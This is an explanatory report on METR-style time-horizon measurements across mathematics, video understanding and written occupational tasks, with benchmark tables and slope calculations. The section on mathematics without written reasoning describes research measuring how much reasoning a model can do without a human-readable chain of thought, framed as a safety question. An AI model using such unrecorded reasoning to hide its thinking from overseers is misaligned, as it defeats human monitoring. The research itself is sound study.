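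Both tests have since become too easy for the best AIs. In 2025, an AI researcher quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog recalled that companies were still reporting scores on grade-school mathematics in 2024. Within about a year, AIs had come close to the maximum score on MATH and then the AIME, and had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

On a saturated test, a single question can more than double the estimated horizon. Suppose every Mock AIME problem took 30 minutes and the slope were 0.6. An AI that solved 43 of the 45 problems would have a horizon of 17 hours, and one that solved 44 would have a horizon of 40 hours. If it solved all 45, the results would set no upper limit on its horizon.

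### GPQA Diamond's vanishing slope

GPQA Diamond is a set of expert-level multiple-choice science questions. Its task lengths are more reliable than those of the contests because they come from experts' time estimates for each question. Questions with longer estimates were clearly harder for GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, but hardly any harder for Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. So on this test, unlike Mock AIME, the slope shrank as AIs improved.

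METR names the small number of questions and their narrow range of lengths as sources of noise. Both matter more when an AI gets nearly every question right. If a test had a hundred 15-minute questions and a hundred 60-minute ones, and the true slope were 0.6, an AI with a one-hour horizon would fail about 23 of the short questions and 50 of the long ones, an obvious difference. An AI with a 32-hour horizon would fail only one or two of the short ones and about five of the long ones, so three more chance mistakes on the short questions would hide the slope.

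Chance should sometimes make the slope look too steep as well as too shallow, so it doesn't explain why the strongest AIs in particular would have shallow curves. Errors in the experts' time estimates don't explain this either, because they would flatten the curves of weak AIs too.

Wrong answer keys are a better candidate. If the key is wrong, an AI that answers correctly loses the mark, however short the question is. These false mistakes can make up most of a strong AI's failures, but they hardly matter for a weak AI because it makes so many real ones. The table shows the results on the imaginary test if 5% of the answers in the key are wrong at both lengths and, for simplicity, nobody gets a question right by guessing.

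| | 15-minute questions | 60-minute questions | Slope | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI, correct key | 77% | 50% | 0.60 | 1 hour |
| Weaker AI, 5% of key wrong | 73% | 48% | 0.55 | 53 minutes |
| Stronger AI, correct key | 98.5% | 95.3% | 0.60 | 32 hours |
| Stronger AI, 5% of key wrong | 93.6% | 90.5% | 0.21 | about 1,500 hours |

With the faulty key, the stronger AI's slope drops below 0.25, the level at which METR stops trusting a horizon, and its horizon becomes implausibly long. METR also saw a long horizon and a shallow slope in o3-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. METR suggested an item response analysis to check whether errors in the answer key were responsible. This analysis would tend to reveal questions with wrong keys, because strong AIs would do no better on them than weak ones.

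Even carefully made tests can contain many errors. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that experts wrote and checked. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Some of those errors may not have affected the answer, and the figure can't be applied to GPQA Diamond, but a 5% error rate is plausible.

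METR's results don't establish whether wrong answer keys explain the vanishing slope. If wrong keys are the cause, the flaw is in the test, and long science questions may still be harder for strong AIs than short ones.

### Mathematics without written reasoning

The contest horizons also depend on how much an AI can write before answering. Modern models usually work through a problem in text called a *chain of thought*. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) applied METR's method to easy mathematics problems that AIs had to answer immediately. The aim was to measure how much reasoning an AI can do without leaving a record that people can read.

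The 50% horizon was about 3.5 minutes and had been doubling every nine months. It was far shorter than the contest horizons METR had found earlier in 2025, and it was growing about a third as fast as the Mock AIME horizon. Much of the progress in contest mathematics therefore probably came from AIs learning to use written reasoning.

The comparison is loose because the problems were different and the time estimates assume students of different ability. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated how long the median AIME participant would need for each problem, whereas METR's Mock AIME lengths assume a much stronger student. Using Claude's estimates could also affect the slope. If they partly reflect how hard the problems are for AI, they would predict AI success better than real human times do.

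### FrontierMath

FrontierMath added problems that take much longer than those in school contests. Epoch AI says a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take several days. The full set now has 338 problems, and the 43 hardest make up Tier 4.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, solved 13% of an earlier version of Tier 4 in each of two runs. It solved slightly different problems each time, for a combined 17%. By September 2026, models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

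A score that high again barely constrains the horizon. If every problem took four hours, 94% would imply a horizon of 96 hours at a slope of 0.6, but more than 8,000 hours, or about four working years, at a slope of 0.25. The score does show that the best AIs now solve nearly all problems of this kind, including most of those that take an expert days.

### Problems nobody had solved

Harder tests increasingly use open problems, which no human has solved. AIs have now settled several that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

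It is tempting to put such a problem at the far end of the length axis, at 80 years. But the years a problem has stayed open don't measure the work it takes. Mathematicians studied the unit distance conjecture intensively, while other Erdős problems of similar age attracted almost no attention. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, note that many of those that AI solved were obscure, and needed only a straightforward change to a known technique. (Thomas Bloom runs the website that catalogues the problems.)

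Hours of failed work don't establish a problem's length either. Jake Boggan, in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026), described spending thousands of hours over 24 years on Barnette's conjecture, a problem in graph theory that an OpenAI model has since solved. His experience shows only that thousands of hours were not enough for one person. METR's adjustment for failed attempts can't help, because an open problem has no successful attempt to adjust.

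Expert guesses are the closest substitute. For each problem in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, mathematicians guessed how long the person best able to solve it would have to work full time to have a 50% chance of success. Their guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, a span of about nine doublings, which is easily enough to measure a slope if the guesses were accurate. But the mathematicians warned that their guesses might be no better than noise, and pure noise would produce a flat curve whatever the true relationship. The guesses also refer to the best person in the world for each problem, who might be far faster than the experts METR hires.

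Epoch AI grades the problems by importance instead. According to *About FrontierMath*, a problem in the lowest of the four grades must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. The higher grades depend on how many mathematicians would care about a solution, and that number has no fixed relation to how many hours the solution would take.

Even when a problem is solved, it is sometimes unclear whether to credit AI. In August 2026, Epoch AI credited humans with solving a famous problem about a symmetry group called M₂₃, although they had worked with AI and one of them said it was practically impossible to separate the contributions. In September, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for problems where AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously. Anyone plotting a success curve would have to count each such case as a success or a failure.

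#### Success rates with no length attached

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, presenting solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are about 9% of the total. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of the 4,000, and another 27% as solutions of special cases. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs.

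Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one agent. Leech and colleagues put the average computing used per result at three hours of ChatGPT Pro. This figure is the AI's time and can't be used as an estimate of the time a person would need.

Unless we know how long the problems take people, a 9% success rate doesn't show how success changes with length. The model might solve nearly all of the shortest tenth of the problems and almost none of the rest, or 9% of the problems at every length. The rate also depends on more than the AI itself. Leech and colleagues contrast it with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Easier problems, more computing or both could explain the higher rate.

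Other tests have published the number of problems tried. Adamczewski and Bloom consider this number essential and call announced solutions without it "a numerator without a denominator". Their benchmark has 68 conjectures that Bloom chose as especially interesting and difficult. An AI gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They also describe an earlier project that ran an AI on 353 statements of Erdős problems, chosen simply because volunteers had already translated them into Lean.

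| Open problems | Number tried | Settled | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October run | about 4,000 | about 234 in full | 6% |
| Bloom's selection, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| Erdős statements already in Lean | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |

The rates do not provide a ranking because Bloom's problems were harder on average than those in the bottom row, and OpenAI's model did not have to produce a Lean proof to count as successful. Four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, settled none of Bloom's 68 problems.

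#### Working time and proof length

Adamczewski and Bloom also gave GPT-6 Astra extra attempts, some with larger budgets. It settled five of the conjectures at least once:

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | AI working time when successful |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | 5–19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | 8–17 hours |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 41 hours |

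The two problems that Astra settled every time never took it more than 19 hours, and the others it settled always took 20 or more. These results look like part of a success curve with the AI's own working time as the length, but the curve also needs lengths for the failures. Astra made another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures and failed every time, and nobody knows how long those conjectures would have taken it.

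A problem's age is again a poor predictor of AI success. Erdős Problem 1, which dates from 1931, asks how small the numbers in a set can be if every selection from the set has a different total, as with 1, 2, 4 and 8. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture about it in half its attempts, and one of the successful attempts cost $405.

Costs also look very different once they include failures. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI put the total cost of ten results it announced in August at roughly $2,000, or $200 each. Adamczewski and Bloom spent over $220,000 on all their attempts and got five results. Their problems were different and needed Lean proofs, so the ratio between the two costs can't be used to work out how many failures OpenAI had.

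Proof length has the same weakness as working time, since an unsolved problem has no proof to measure. Proof length also depends on which results the writer can cite without proving them. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines of Lean. The 18 pages could cite a deep earlier theorem, whereas the Lean version had to prove it. A 62-page paper in OpenAI's October release relies on two new results from other papers in the release, so its length understates the work behind it.

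Problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published avoid much of this trouble. The First Proof project uses questions that came up in its contributors' research and have short proofs that never appeared online. For seven of the ten problems in its second round, a referee gave a passing grade to at least one of four AI systems. Ten problems are too few to plot a curve of success rate against task length, but contributors had solved them all, so a larger set could include measured human times if contributors recorded their hours.

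## Video understanding

In tests of video understanding, an AI answers a question about a video, usually by choosing from several answers. Every video has an exact running time, so researchers can plot success against video length without timing people on the task. On the main benchmarks of 2024 and 2025, the curve is almost flat. Harder questions from 2026 give steeper curves, though most are still much shallower than the curve for software tasks.

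### From seconds to an hour

*Video-MME* (Fu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) contains 900 videos, grouped by length into three sets that average 81 seconds, 9 minutes and 41 minutes. Each video has three questions, each with four options.

| | Under 2 minutes | 4–15 minutes | 30–60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.7% | 74.3% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 70.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with subtitles | 84.5% | 81.0% | 77.4% |
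| Median footage needed to answer | 26 seconds | 2 min 45 s | 14 min 51 s |

Average video length doubles almost five times from the first group to the last. After correcting for guessing, Gemini 1.5 Pro's log-odds of success fall by 0.87 over that range, or about 0.18 per doubling. GPT-4o's fall at almost the same rate. If the drop had been 0.6 per doubling, Gemini would have scored about 35% on the longest videos, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

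Even a slope of 0.18 may overstate the effect of length itself. Fu and colleagues point out that the long videos came with more reasoning questions, which are harder at any length. Many models also received a fixed number of frames, so they had less detail from long videos. GPT-4o received up to 384 frames, or about one every six seconds of a 41-minute video. Subtitles supply some of the missing information, and with them Gemini's slope drops to about 0.10.

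METR found similar results on two other benchmarks in 2025. On LongVideoBench, whose videos run from 8 seconds to an hour, GPT-4o's success rate fell by only about 10 percentage points from the shortest group to the longest. Most models did worse on 8–15 second videos than on 15–60 second ones. On LVBench, video length barely affected success, but this is weaker evidence because the benchmark contains only long videos. *Caption-once, Frames-on-Demand* (2026) gives their average length as 68 minutes, so their lengths probably span few doublings over which success could decline.

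METR didn't report a horizon for video because most models' success rates on Video-MME depended too weakly on video length, with slopes below its cut-off of 0.25. The slope also shrank as models improved. Extrapolating from Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores, METR estimated that the model would score below 50% only on videos more than 1,000 minutes long, although the benchmark's longest videos last an hour.

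The result also depends heavily on how the calculation treats guessing. With METR's correction for lucky guesses, the horizon is the point where Gemini 1.5 Pro's score falls to 62.5%, not 50%. Its curve reaches that score at about two hours, less than an eighth of the uncorrected estimate. As with SWE-Lancer, METR suggests using a plain percentage score instead.

### Does irrelevant footage hide the effect?

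Answering a question about an hour-long video may require only a few seconds of it. *WorldMM* (Yeo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "Where did I leave my glasses?" with a question about the second half of a soccer match, which requires much more footage. If most questions are like the one about the glasses, success could depend strongly on how much footage the answer requires but show little relation to the video's total length.

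METR tested this idea on CG-Bench (Chen, Liu et al., 2024), a set of questions about videos of 10 to 80 minutes. Annotators wrote the questions and marked the segments containing the evidence for each answer. The marked segments average 19 seconds, in videos that average 27 minutes. METR ran GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 3,000 of the questions and compared its success with the total length of the marked segments.

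Success fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling in length, with a 95% range from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. This range is consistent with no decline, but it rules out a steep one. GPT-4o mini answered 48.7% of the questions correctly, and at that level a slope of 0.6 would mean a fall of about 12 points per doubling. The 2.1-point fall, the largest in METR's range, corresponds to a slope of only about 0.10.

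The marked segments may not give a fair test. *Searching Videos as Trees* (2026) reports that some are inaccurate and that the evidence often also appears elsewhere in the video. These problems would flatten the curve.

Models receive only some of a video's frames, which could flatten the trend further. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o 128 frames per video, or about one every 13 seconds of a 27-minute video. At that rate, a 5-second segment would often fall between two frames, while a one-minute segment would contain four or five. If GPT-4o mini received similarly spaced frames, longer segments were more likely to appear in them, which could have cancelled out any extra difficulty in understanding those segments.

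Irrelevant footage can't explain why Gemini's success falls so slowly with video length on Video-MME. For a sample of questions, Fu and colleagues asked extra annotators to find the shortest set of clips that would convince a person that an answer was right. These clips made up 35% of the video in the short group, 28% in the medium group and 41% in the long group. The footage needed therefore grows about as fast as the video itself, and plotting Gemini's success against it gives a slope of 0.17 instead of 0.18.

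### Questions that don't need the video

Video length can't make a question harder if the AI doesn't need the video to answer it. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked 115 video benchmarks for questions like this in *Video-Index*. The table compares the scores of random guessing, the better of two 2026 models given only the question and options, and a model also given 32 frames of the video.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Without the video | With 32 frames |
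|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 25% | 52% | 70% |
| LongVideoBench | 21% | 51% | 60% |
| LVBench | 25% | 29% | 46% |
| CG-Bench | 15% | 48% | 57% |

On CG-Bench, a 2026 model that never saw the videos did about as well as GPT-4o mini did with them. (The CG-Bench figures come from only 120 questions.)

These shortcuts flatten a curve as lucky guesses do. If a model could answer 52% of Video-MME's questions at every video length without watching, Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores would imply a slope of 0.25 instead of 0.18. But this correction doesn't suit Gemini 1.5 Pro, because Fu and colleagues used that model to filter out questions it could answer from the text alone. Shortcuts also can't explain the result on LVBench, where models without the video did little better than chance.

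Even when a model needs the video, it often needs only part of it. When Song and colleagues gave models one continuous tenth of each video, the models kept a median of 78% of their full-video accuracy across the 51 benchmarks with complete results for this test.

### The 2026 models

To make a harder test, Song and colleagues selected 840 questions that had resisted these shortcuts. The AIs worked as agents, with tools for extracting frames, jumping to a chosen moment and zooming in. Accuracy fell clearly with video length:

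| Video length | Questions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 seconds | 335 | 89% | 85% | 86% |
| 30 seconds–2 minutes | 114 | 76% | 67% | 66% |
| 2–10 minutes | 141 | 74% | 69% | 65% |
| Over 10 minutes | 164 | 67% | 51% | 47% |

If videos typically last 15 seconds in the shortest group and 30 minutes in the longest, and guessing would get one answer in five right, the slopes are about 0.21 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.28 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.32 for Claude Opus 5. Two of the three would pass METR's cut-off. But the curves aren't smooth, because accuracy hardly changes between the two middle groups. The questions also come from 76 different benchmarks, so those about long videos may be harder for reasons unrelated to length.

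In other recent results, the effect of video length depends on what the question requires. *DataVista* (2026) tests models on videos that present data. GPT-5 scored about 68% on videos of up to nine minutes and 59% on longer ones, but subtitles cut the gap between the shortest and longest groups from 8.9 points to 1.4. GPT-4o scored between 55% and 58% at every length. *HIMMEL* (2026) found that all the models it compared on LongVideoBench, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, did worse on longer videos. The scores for one small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, imply a slope of roughly 0.13.

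Video length seems to matter more when an AI has to locate a moment in a video than when it has to answer questions about the video. *OmniCompass* (2026) compared ten models on videos under 90 seconds and videos of five minutes or more. All ten were worse at locating moments in the longer videos, but only six were worse at answering questions about them.

*Moment-Video* (2026), which tests models on events that last only a moment, found the steepest fall. Average accuracy was 17% on videos of 20–60 seconds, 12% on those of one to three minutes and 4% on longer ones. If the last group typically runs for five minutes, the slope is about 0.5, close to METR's figure for software. *Video-HolmesV2* (2026) found an almost steady decline with length on questions that require reasoning about a story. Both benchmarks compare groups of videos that also differ in content, so length may not be the only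 cause.

*VideoAtlas* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of length, because it compares existing benchmarks with versions stretched to ten hours. On Video-MME, an agent that could navigate the video lost 0.7 points with a Qwen model and 7.1 with Gemini. A method using evenly spaced frames lost 13.2 points, and one relying on written captions lost 28.2. Much of the drop therefore depends on how the AI searches the video.

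### Few steps, or the wrong measure?

METR suggests the curves are flat because a question about an hour of video may need no more reasoning steps than one about a minute of video. Video-MME's questions average 12 words for short videos and 15 for long ones, which is consistent with this explanation, though a short question can still require many reasoning steps.

*Video-MME-v2* (2026) varies the reasoning while keeping the video the same, by asking four questions about each video. In some sets, each question builds on the one before, and all five models examined did steadily worse from the first question to the last. In other sets, the questions test the same skill without building on each other, and accuracy stayed roughly level. Accuracy can therefore fall a long way with no change in video length. However, when questions build on each other, the later ones are harder by design, so the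 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps.

METR also suggests that video length is a poor measure of the time a person needs. Someone with a video player can skip ahead, watch at double speed or look through the thumbnails. If people answer questions about hour-long videos almost as quickly as questions about short ones, the tasks are much closer in length than the videos are. The same AI results would then show success falling more steeply with task length.

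This explanation can be checked against Video-MME's numbers. Gemini 1.5 Pro's slope would reach 0.25 if questions about the long videos took people 11 times as long as questions about the short ones, and 0.6 if they took only 2.7 times as long. The median footage needed is 34 times as long for the long videos, so people would have to skim most of it to get the ratio down to 2.7. Skipping could plausibly lift the slope above METR's cut-off, but it probably can't make it as steep as the slope for software. This explanation could account for more on CG-Bench, where a person who knew where to look would need to watch only about 19 seconds.

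Timing people on the same questions would help separate the two explanations. Each person would get the question and an ordinary video player, and the clock would run until they answered. If people took 15 times as long on hour-long videos as on shorter ones while AIs did only slightly worse, then AI success really would fall little with task length. If people took only two or three times as long, the curve would be flat mostly because it uses running time as the measure. The timings would also need to account for failed attempts, which can be common. Song and colleagues' volunteers answered only 55% of the Video-Index questions correctly, fewer than any of the three agents in the table above.

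In 2025, METR looked for data on how long people take to answer questions about videos and found no readily available source. Newer benchmarks don't appear to provide it either. Video-Index and Video-MME-v2 both report human accuracy, which was 94.9% on Video-MME-v2, compared with 66.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Video-MME-v2 also reports 3,300 hours of human work, but that total covers writing and checking the questions, so it doesn't show how long a person takes to answer one.

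## Written work across occupations

Mertens and colleagues at MIT collected more than 12,000 estimates of how long written tasks take from people with experience of the jobs, and compared them with how often AI answers were good enough to use. The success rate falls with a slope of only 0.08 per doubling of task length, too shallow to pass METR's cut-off of 0.25.

The study first appeared in April 2026, with about 17,000 ratings of AI answers. Mertens and colleagues revised it in July with more than 60,000. The figures below come from the July version unless the text mentions April.

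### How the study worked

The tasks come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists 18,786 tasks. GPT-4 selected the 11,768 for which it estimated that a language model would cut the time a worker needs by at least 10%, which removed most physical work. GPT-5 then wrote six concrete examples of each remaining task. Each example was at most about 150 words long and contained all the information needed to answer it.

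One O\*NET task is to prepare restaurant bills. In GPT-5's example, the payment system has failed, and the AI must write three bills for one table, with different taxes on food and alcohol and half-price appetizers. A rater thought this would take a person five minutes. One AI failed because it charged $6 for half a plate of calamari on each of two bills, when the whole plate cost $6. In a four-hour example, the AI must prepare a presentation on a delayed software project, and in a one-week example, it must design a nine-month leadership program for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees.

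Each example went to five of 41 AI models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Each model had one attempt per example, no tools and a limit of 700 words.

The raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid online studies, and needed at least six months' experience in the occupation. After confirming that the example was realistic and representative of the task, they rated the five answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AIs had written them, and estimated how long the task would take. Mertens and colleagues discarded and replaced about 43% of their initial data, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausible times. The final dataset had 60,845 ratings, covering 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

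An answer succeeds if it scores 7 or more, meaning a manager would accept it without edits as at least "minimally sufficient". The models succeeded 60% of the time. The median task takes a person 2 hours 45 minutes.

### A small drop over a wide range

When a task takes ten times as long, the log-odds of success fall by 0.27, which lowers a 60% success rate by 6.6 percentage points. The table compares success rates from the curve fitted to all 41 models together with those from a curve that has the same success rate at one hour but METR's usual slope.

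| Task length | Fitted curve | Same curve with a slope of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 93% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 19% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 3% |

Pooling many models can flatten a curve, so Mertens and colleagues also fitted each model separately. With few exceptions, the separate curves were not systematically steeper than the pooled one, and even the steepest were much flatter than METR's.

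Part of the small slope comes from differences between occupations. Engineers and managers have longer tasks than drivers or healthcare assistants, and AIs do worse on their work. Adjusting for each occupation's success rate and the raters' backgrounds reduces the slope to 0.17 per tenfold increase in task length, or 0.05 per doubling. Someone deciding which of their own writing tasks to give to an AI would therefore learn very little from how long each one takes.

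Data on how people use AI also suggest a shallow curve. The Decoder reports figures from Anthropic's analysis of a million requests that other software sent to Claude in November 2025. Claude succeeded on about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take more than five hours. If typical lengths in the two groups were 30 minutes and eight hours, the slope would be about 0.15. Anthropic puts the 50% horizon in these data at about 3.5 hours, compared with two hours for the same model on METR's tasks.

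These figures are weaker evidence than the MIT ratings because Claude itself judged which tasks succeeded and estimated how long they would take a person. Users also choose which tasks to send, and if they hold back long ones they expect Claude to fail, the curve will look flatter than it would for all their work.

### Do slopes differ between occupations?

Mertens and colleagues estimated a separate slope for each of 22 job families. The table shows half of them. A negative slope means that AIs did slightly better on longer tasks.

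| Job family | Success rate | Slope per tenfold increase | 95% range | Slope per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care | 66% | 0.39 | 0.17 to 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Architecture and engineering | 55% | 0.34 | 0.18 to 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Computing and mathematics | 56% | 0.29 | 0.17 to 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Management | 56% | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Science | 55% | 0.24 | 0.10 to 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Business and finance | 56% | 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.30 | 0.05 |
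| Education | 61% | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Office support | 64% | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 65% | 0.06 | −0.08 to 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Legal | 50% | −0.07 | −0.46 to 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 68% | −0.21 | −1.05 to 0.63 | −0.06 |

About half of the 22 slopes can't be distinguished from zero, for different reasons. The healthcare estimate rests on more than 5,000 ratings, so the true slope is probably close to flat. The legal estimate rests on only 600, and its range includes slopes as steep as the one for computing.

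In April, Mertens and colleagues wrote that the slopes "differ sharply" between job families. Their steepest estimate was then 0.93 per tenfold increase in task length. It is now 0.39, with about three and a half times as many ratings. Extreme estimates often shrink like this when they are largely due to chance.

A standard heterogeneity test also suggests that chance could explain much of the remaining spread. The calculation is this report's own and uses the slopes and standard errors in the July table. It starts with an average of the 22 slopes that gives more weight to the precise ones, which comes to 0.19. It then adds up how far each family lies from that average:

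Q = sum of ((family's slope − average slope) ÷ standard error)²

Personal care, for example, lies 1.8 standard errors above the average and adds 3.4 to Q. If every family had the same true slope, Q would average 21, one less than the number of families. The actual Q is about 29. Chance alone would produce a Q at least that large about 12% of the time, so the table doesn't clearly show that the slopes differ.

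It doesn't show that they are equal either. The same method's best estimate is that the real slopes typically differ from the average by about 0.05. Most families would then have slopes between 0.08 and 0.30 per tenfold increase. Some pairs do look different. The gap between engineering and healthcare practitioners is 2.6 standard errors, which would be convincing if someone had chosen that pair in advance, but it is one of 231 possible pairs.

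Computing occupations offer the most useful comparison with METR because they include the people whose work most resembles METR's tasks. Yet their slope is 0.09 per doubling, compared with METR's 0.6. The mix of occupations therefore can't explain the whole gap between the two studies. The gap must have more to do with the tasks within each occupation, or with how each study measured length and success.

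### Larger models and newer models

Mertens and colleagues found that larger models mainly do better on short tasks, while newer models do better at every length. They counted a model as large if it had more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and as new if it came out in 2025. Their regressions imply these success rates:

| Task length | Small | Large | Older | Newer |
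|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 64% | 74% | 64% | 72% |
| 1 hour | 59% | 67% | 58% | 66% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 60% | 51% | 60% |
| 100 hours | 48% | 52% | 44% | 54% |

Large models lead smaller ones by about 10 percentage points on the shortest tasks and about 5 on the longest. Their curve is therefore steeper, with a slope of 0.10 per doubling of task length, compared with 0.07 for smaller models. Newer models lead older ones by 8 to 10 points at every task length, and the two slopes are almost identical. The pattern remains when the analysis considers size and release date together.

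Mertens and colleagues speculate that long tasks may require extra training in combining many smaller steps, which model size alone doesn't provide. The size groups are also uncertain because companies often keep model sizes secret. The finding about newer models is firmer, and it matches the pattern on METR's tasks, where progress moves the curve without changing its steepness much.

### Crashing waves and rising tides

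Mertens and colleagues use the two slopes to describe two ways automation could arrive. On a steep curve, an AI nearly always succeeds on short tasks and nearly always fails on long ones, with a narrow band of task lengths in between. As AIs improve, this band moves towards longer tasks, and AIs go from almost always failing to almost always succeeding on the tasks it passes. Mertens and colleagues call this a *crashing wave* and think METR's results fit it. On a flat curve, the same improvement raises success rates moderately at every length, which they call a *rising tide*.

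In *How will AI automation hit*, an article from MIT's business school, Murray quotes Mertens, who compares AI automation to water reaching people on a beach. A wave knocks a few people over, but in the MIT results, "we see the water rising around everyone, step by step".

The best models of spring 2024 had an estimated success rate of 67% on tasks of about six minutes and 44% on tasks of about five days. They could sometimes complete almost any written task, but almost all of their work needed checking. By the third quarter of 2025, the success rate on 90-minute tasks had risen from about 60% to just over 70%.

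How sudden the change feels depends on the speed of progress as well as the slope. For any one task length, the yearly rise in the log-odds of success equals the slope multiplied by the number of times the horizon doubles in a year. On METR's tasks, with a slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of 131 days, that is about 1.7 a year. Mertens and colleagues estimate 0.41 for written work. A success rate of 30% would rise to about 70% after a year at METR's rate, but only to 39% at the rate for written work. If progress on written work became four times as fast, the change would be abrupt even if the curve stayed just as flat, and it would reach short and long tasks together.

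A smooth average can also hide sudden changes in individual tasks. Written tasks might be like many of METR's, which an AI either always completes or always fails. If each task switched from failure to success at a different time, the average would rise gradually, but a worker who mostly does one kind of task could still face a sudden change. The MIT data can't rule this out, because each example was given to only five models.

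Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, treats the study as complementary to METR's work in his newsletter *Import AI 452* and stresses that gradual change can still be large. Mertens and colleagues project that AIs will succeed on most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030 if progress continues at the pace of 2024 and 2025. They call this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. But the projection uses no model released after August 2025, so it leaves out more than a year of rapid progress.

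Mertens told Murray that people shouldn't read the success rates as shares of work that companies could automate, partly because the AIs in the study received all the information they needed. At work, that information may be incomplete or hard to bring together.

### Could the study's design have flattened the curve?

O\*NET has no tasks as short as METR's few-second ones, and Mertens and colleagues considered whether this could explain why their curve is flatter than METR's. When they refitted METR's data without the shortest tasks, the slope only fell from 1.08 to 0.99 per tenfold increase in task length, so the missing short tasks probably explain little of the difference.

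The 700-word limit may have hurt AIs' performance on tasks that need long answers, but this would make the curve steeper, not flatter. Also, 84% of the answers were under 600 words.

The short format could still have flattened the curve in another way. GPT-5 was instructed to write examples that a good answer could cover in three pages, however long the task would take a person, so the AI's answer to the one-week example is about as long as its answer to a one-hour example. In the leadership program, the AI only has to describe a design, while a specialist at a real company might spend most of the week interviewing managers, negotiating with the union and revising drafts. If the rater included that work in the one-week estimate, the task was much shorter for the AI than its label suggests. Mertens and colleagues rely on the raters' confirmation that each example was realistic and representative,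 but a realistic description can still leave out most of the work.

#### Doubtful task lengths

The blog post *Rising Tides*, whose author drafted it with help from several AI models, questions the time estimates for two of the published examples. The author considers a week much too generous for the leadership program and doubts that 30 minutes is right for planning a tutoring session with a student who has dyslexia. The session itself lasts 30 minutes, so the rater may have reported its length instead of the planning time.

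Errors like these flatten a curve, although Mertens and colleagues calculate that the errors would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole gap with METR. Another possible bias would make the fitted curve too steep. Nearly all the raters estimated the time after reading the AIs' answers, and if a good answer made a task seem quick, successes would cluster among the tasks labeled as short.

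#### Raters instead of tests

METR scores its tasks with a program, while the MIT study uses human raters. Mertens and colleagues chose human raters because much real work has no single right answer, and managers judge it by reading the result. *Rising Tides* raises several problems with this approach. A "minimally sufficient" legal brief isn't much use if a lawyer has to check every line. Raters may also have become tired or more generous on long tasks, and Prolific is popular enough with AI developers that many raters probably guessed that an AI had written the answers.

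The low standard for success doesn't seem to explain why the curve is flat. In April, the slope per tenfold increase in task length was 0.31 for minimally sufficient answers, 0.30 for answers of at least average quality and 0.23 for superior ones. A stricter standard lowered success at every length without making the curve steeper. Careless rating doesn't seem to matter much either, since raters who failed one attention check produced the same slope as those who failed none.

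Neither check rules out that raters were more generous on long tasks, which could raise scores at every standard. Rating mistakes in either direction would also flatten the curve. Suppose the true success rate falls from 80% on short tasks to 40% on long ones, and raters misjudge a fifth of the good answers and a fifth of the bad ones. The measured rate would fall only from 68% to 44%, and the slope would shrink by almost half. Errors of this size would explain only part of the gap between the METR and MIT results, because METR's slope is about seven times as steep.

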